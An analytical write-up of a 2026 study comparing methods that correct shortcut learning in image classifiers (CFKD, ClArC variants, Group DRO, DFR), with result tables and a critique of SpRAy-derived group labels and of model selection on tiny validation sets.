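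| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
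| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first in six settings and RR-ClArC in two. On CelebA Blond, only CFKD gained more than 2.4 points. DFR did best where it had more pictures or where the valid feature was complex. DFR gained 10 points on Follicles, where its balanced set had 93 pictures per group and the network still misclassified about 18% of them.

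P-ClArC and Group DRO both improved the AGA in every setting, but in the experiments of Dreyer and colleagues, P-ClArC sometimes ruined a network. Delzer and Bender trained the network further after the projection, which may partly explain the difference because it lets the later layers adapt to the changed activations. They also searched all the layers for the best place to project.

The ranking reverses on asymmetric Camelyon17. DFR, P-ClArC and Group DRO gained about 6 points each, while the two methods with the best averages gained nothing. Delzer and Bender could not find out why CFKD failed. The counterfactuals looked plausible. Some changed the cells, while others changed mainly the colour. Judging whether such an image is realistic, and which class it belongs to, takes a pathologist's knowledge.

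The WGA figures, also in percent, give a less clear winner.

| Setting | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 37.3 | 50.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 63.0 | 58.8 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 27.6 | 4.8 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 14.3 | 42.7 | 1.5 |
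| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 38.8 | 39.4 | 35.8 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 55.8 | 43.0 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 62.6 | 53.9 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 65.3 | 75.6 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Mean | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 47.9 | 48.4 | 35.8 |

CFKD leads RR-ClArC by an average of 5.1 points on AGA but only 2.9 points on WGA. Each method is ahead in four settings, and they tie on Follicles. CFKD's WGA was much lower than RR-ClArC's on both versions of Camelyon17, and on the asymmetric version it was lower than before correction. A hospital most concerned about the patients its classifier served worst would have a reason to prefer RR-ClArC for this task.

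Some of the differences could be due to chance. On CelebA Blond, the smallest test group has 165 pictures, so a WGA of about 50% has a standard error of almost 4 percentage points. That is about the size of the gap between RR-ClArC and CFKD on the symmetric version. The Follicles groups are much smaller.

The Squares pictures vary mainly in the brightness of the square and the background, so Delzer and Bender could map each network's decisions against these two values. A perfect network's boundary would be a vertical line at a square brightness of 0.5. The uncorrected network for symmetric Squares had a nearly horizontal boundary, so its decisions depended almost entirely on the background. Group DRO moved about half of the minority region to the correct side, but the new boundary was ragged and the network was less accurate on some majority pictures. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC corrected part of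 the minority region without harming performance on the majority groups, and CFKD's boundary came close to the vertical line.

The better methods also tend to need more computation. P-ClArC needed at most 25 epochs of extra training, usually one to two minutes, and DFR also converged within a few epochs. Group DRO needed several hundred epochs and sometimes more than a thousand, though never more than two hours. RR-ClArC sometimes took over 200 epochs, and each combination of settings needed its own training run. CFKD needed the most computation because it generated four counterfactuals for every picture.

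### Choosing a model with two pictures per group

Each ClArC method has settings to choose, such as the layer, the class used to compute the artifact's direction v, and the way of estimating v. RR-ClArC also has a penalty strength, for which Delzer and Bender tried values from 0.1 to 10⁷. They trained many versions and kept the one with the highest AGA on the validation pictures.

With two pictures in a minority group, the group's validation accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and one picture changes the AGA by 12.5 points. If a corrected network classifies every majority picture and half of all minority pictures correctly, its true AGA is 75%. In a symmetric setting, it still has a 1 in 16 chance of a 100% validation AGA, by classifying all four minority validation pictures correctly. P-ClArC's layers, classes and types of direction already allow 52 combinations. If each had an independent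 1 in 16 chance, at least one would reach 100% by luck 97% of the time. The networks are not independent, since they share a starting point and the same few validation pictures, but a long search is still more likely to select a network that was lucky on those pictures.

On the validation set, the uncorrected network for symmetric Camelyon17 had an overall accuracy of 99% and an AGA of 75%, which means it classified both pictures in one minority group correctly and both in the other wrongly. Its AGA on the test set was 55.3%, so the validation estimate was nearly 20 points too high even before anyone had tuned a correction.

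In some settings, the validation pictures also led to the wrong choice. For asymmetric Blond, P-ClArC worked best on the validation pictures when projecting after the first layer, but on the test pictures it worked best at layer 6. For Follicles, the chosen version of P-ClArC reached an AGA of 76.6%. Using a pattern concept activation vector instead of classifier weights would have raised this to 81.1% and moved P-ClArC from last place among the corrections to third. For Squares, validation and test results followed the same trend, probably because two pictures represent a simple group well enough.

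RR-ClArC was affected most by this problem, because it has the most settings and small changes to them could change the result drastically. Good settings did not carry over even between the two versions of a dataset. DFR and Group DRO have few settings to tune, so there were fewer chances to pick a model that scored well by chance. The results therefore depend on both the methods and how hard they are to tune on 200 pictures. This is a realistic test for somebody with this little data, but it probably understates what RR-ClArC can do with a larger validation set.

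### The advantages CFKD had

In their 2025 comparison, Bender and colleagues considered CFKD at a disadvantage because it did not use group labels, while the other methods had perfect ones. But CFKD's teacher was an "oracle", a network that Delzer and Bender had trained on a version of the dataset with equally large groups. A developer who had such a dataset could train the classifier on it directly and would not need a correction. The oracle stands in for a human expert, and it passes on information from unbiased pictures that the other methods never received.

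The oracle also influenced model selection. For CFKD, Delzer and Bender chose the number of training epochs by feedback accuracy, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as true. This measure does not depend on the two minority pictures in the validation set, which caused much trouble for the ClArC methods.

A human teacher would have to judge four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 pictures, or 4,000 in total, whereas the rival methods need one group label per picture. Bender and colleagues call human feedback on thousands of images impractical for large experiments, but they did test a person as the teacher on Squares, with a correlation of 0.6 instead of 0.96. One round of CFKD improved the network, though less than with the oracle. Judging the brightness of a square is easy, so this test is little evidence of how well experts would judge altered tissue.

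The control experiments show that the teacher's answers matter. A teacher that answered at random reduced the network to chance performance. Adding pictures that a diffusion model had varied without feedback raised the AGA by 4 points on symmetric Squares and 12 on symmetric Smiling, compared with 43 and 28 for CFKD, and did not change it on the other three datasets.

Part of CFKD's gain may be unrelated to the shortcut. CFKD also improved networks trained on data with no correlation between the artifact and the class, from which Bender and colleagues infer that the teacher passes on knowledge about other, unknown artifacts. A network trained on 800 pictures may also benefit from any additional correctly labelled ones, especially where it disagrees with a better-trained teacher. In either case, the AGA combines this general improvement with the effect of removing the shortcut, so the table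 doesn't show how much each contributes.

Bender helped develop CFKD and co-wrote the 2025 paper with Delzer and four others. That paper already included the four symmetric settings and Follicles, and its figures for CFKD, Group DRO and P-ClArC are identical to those in the 2026 study, so the later study does not independently confirm the results for these settings. The asymmetric settings, the WGA figures and the tests of SpRAy are new.

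DFR's AGA changed by 4 to 9 points in four of the five shared settings, rising in two and falling in two. The figure for the uncorrected Follicles network rose from 65.9% to 72.5%, although the results of the four methods other than DFR stayed the same. A different starting network should have changed those results too, so one of the two baseline figures may be a mistake. With the newer baseline, CFKD's gain on Follicles is 11 points instead of 18.

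However, CFKD received less tuning. Delzer and Bender could not run a full search of its settings, so they tried only a few configurations and ran one round of the method. They mostly used its developers' settings, which may already have suited these datasets, since the 2025 paper used the same datasets.

The choice of competitors also limits what can be concluded from the ranking. Delzer and Bender left out Reactive ClArC as too recent, although Bareeva and colleagues had published it in 2024. Its selective correction might have reduced the damage that P-ClArC does to valid features. They left out augmentative ClArC because it is conceptually almost identical to P-ClArC, but the two had produced very different results in earlier tests.

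Much of the advantage in the 2026 table may also depend on training the network from scratch. Bender and colleagues repeated the symmetric Camelyon17 experiment with UNI, a foundation model for tissue images. When they trained only a linear classifier on UNI's features, the uncorrected AGA was 70.6%, compared with 55.3% for the ResNet-18 trained from scratch. CFKD added 4.6 points for UNI and 23.4 for the ResNet-18. When they fine-tuned UNI, CFKD added 2.7 points.

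### SpRAy as a source of group labels

DFR, Group DRO and ClArC require labels for which pictures contain the artifact, and such labels rarely exist. Delzer and Bender therefore repeated the experiment with labels from SpRAy. They computed concept relevances in several layers of each network, made the spectral embedding (the rows of the eigenvector table), and plotted it with t-SNE and UMAP.

Of four clustering algorithms, including k-means, only DBSCAN, which looks for dense regions of points, produced usable labels, and only occasionally. Delzer and Bender instead outlined the clusters by hand in ViRelAy. This gave labels good enough for the correction experiments in five of the nine settings, in some cases only after extensive tuning. The method failed on both versions of CelebA Blond, symmetric Camelyon17 and one version of Smiling, probably the asymmetric one. The paper's text lists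 the symmetric version instead, but the tables of results and label quality both include that version and leave out the asymmetric one.

The table below covers the minority groups in the training and validation pictures. Delzer and Bender report how many pictures SpRAy assigned to each group and what percentage of those assignments were correct. The last column is calculated from these two figures.

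| Setting | Minority group | True size | Pictures SpRAy assigned | Of these, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | dark square, dark background | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Squares, symmetric | bright square, bright background | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Squares, asymmetric | bright square, dark background | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | not smiling, opaque watermark | 10 | 30 | 6 |
| Smiling, symmetric | smiling, transparent watermark | 10 | 12 | 7 |
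| Camelyon17, asymmetric | metastases, rarer hospital | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Follicles | large primordial | 125 | 92 | 70 |
| Follicles | small growing | 114 | 145 | 92 |

SpRAy worked nearly perfectly when the shortcut was a bright or dark background. When it was a watermark, only 6 of the 30 pictures that SpRAy put in one minority group belonged there. In asymmetric Camelyon17, SpRAy found most of the ten rare pictures, but in the other class, where both hospitals were equally common, only 65% to 71% of its labels were correct, compared with about 50% for guessing. The Follicles rows are less certain because the same table lists 774 growing follicles, while the dataset has only 576.

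The next table compares the corrected networks' AGA when the correction uses true labels and when it uses SpRAy labels. The means in the last row cover only these five settings.

| Setting | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
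| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |
| Mean | 69.6 → 65.7 | 71.0 → 70.2 | 77.6 → 74.3 | 79.1 → 75.8 |

The methods lost 1 to 4 points on average, and 19 of the 20 corrected networks were still better than the uncorrected ones. The exception was RR-ClArC on Follicles, which scored 68.8%, below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. These averages make SpRAy look better than it was, since they leave out the four settings where it gave no usable labels.

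Label errors do not explain all the changes. In symmetric Squares, SpRAy's labels differed from the true ones in about 3 of 1,000 pictures, yet RR-ClArC's result rose by 7 points. In asymmetric Squares, about 7 labels differed, and P-ClArC's result fell by 9 points. Because almost identical labels produced changes this large, gaps of several points between two methods in a single setting are not reliable. For symmetric Smiling, the version of RR-ClArC that ranked twelfth on the mislabelled validation pictures did about as well on the test pictures as the best version with true labels, so the wrong labels harmed the choice of model more than the correction itself.

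### Why the clusters did not match the artifact

Delzer and Bender attribute SpRAy's failures mainly to complex artifacts and rare counterexamples. Gender affects many parts of a face, so the network's relevance maps do not fall into two clear types. A colour cast is simple but often subtle. The failure on the watermark was surprising, because SpRAy's best-known result is finding the source tag on the horse pictures. But some horse pictures had no tag, whereas every Smiling picture has a watermark, with opacity that varies from picture to picture, so the maps form a continuous range instead of two groups. By contrast, when half of the zeros in a coloured version of the MNIST digits were red, the embedding split cleanly into zeros recognised by colour and zeros recognised by shape.

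A group of ten among 500 pictures of a class is also close to the smallest that the nearest-neighbour graph can separate, since ten varied pictures may not be one another's nearest neighbours. *SpRAy (Heatmap Clustering)*, the documentation page of a shortcut-detection toolkit, warns against using the method with very few samples, because spectral clustering becomes unstable, and against using it on heatmaps that are noisy or poorly aligned.

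Small datasets also contain accidental artifacts. A few Camelyon17 pictures from one hospital had a black bar across them. In the symmetric version, these pictures all happened to show healthy tissue, and SpRAy grouped the pictures by the bar instead of the colour cast. On CelebA Blond, it often grouped pictures by background colour. Delzer and Bender treat these as failures because the labels did not match the artifact they were studying, but they might be useful discoveries for an auditor who does not know what to look for. Nobody tested whether the networks relied on the bar or the background colour, and the group scores in the tables measure only the intended artifact.

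Of the analysis settings, the choice of layer had the strongest effect. For Squares, a middle layer gave clearer clusters than a late one, while later layers usually worked best for the other datasets. UMAP separated the groups more sharply than t-SNE but often split the majority group into several pieces, which could mislead someone who doesn't know how many strategies to expect. Heatmaps that were easy for a person to read did not reliably lead to good clusters, and on Squares even poor-looking heatmaps gave good ones. Good clusters depended on the maps within a group resembling one another and differing from those of other groups.

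Delzer and Bender knew the artifact in each dataset, so they could recognise when a plot had separated the right pictures. They doubt that a practitioner without this knowledge would get the same results. The five usable settings are therefore an optimistic estimate of how often SpRAy would supply labels in practice under these conditions.

They also write that they know of no broadly applicable alternative for obtaining group labels on a large scale. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* lists heatmap clustering as one of several ways to detect shortcuts, alongside methods that alter the input or split a model's explanations into separate concepts, but detecting a shortcut does not by itself label every picture. Other methods infer the groups automatically. *Towards Mitigating Spurious Correlations in the Wild* (2023) tested such methods on synthetic digits and ImageNet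 animal pictures, and found that they struggled with the subtler shortcuts. It also found that training methods that rely on group labels are sensitive to even a small fraction of wrong labels.

Delzer and Bender took their labels directly from the hand-drawn clusters. It may take less work to use the clusters only as a starting point for the ranking by artifact direction that Pahde and colleagues tested. With ten minority pictures per group, checking a ranked list would take little time, but the direction would be based on the same few examples that made the clusters unreliable.
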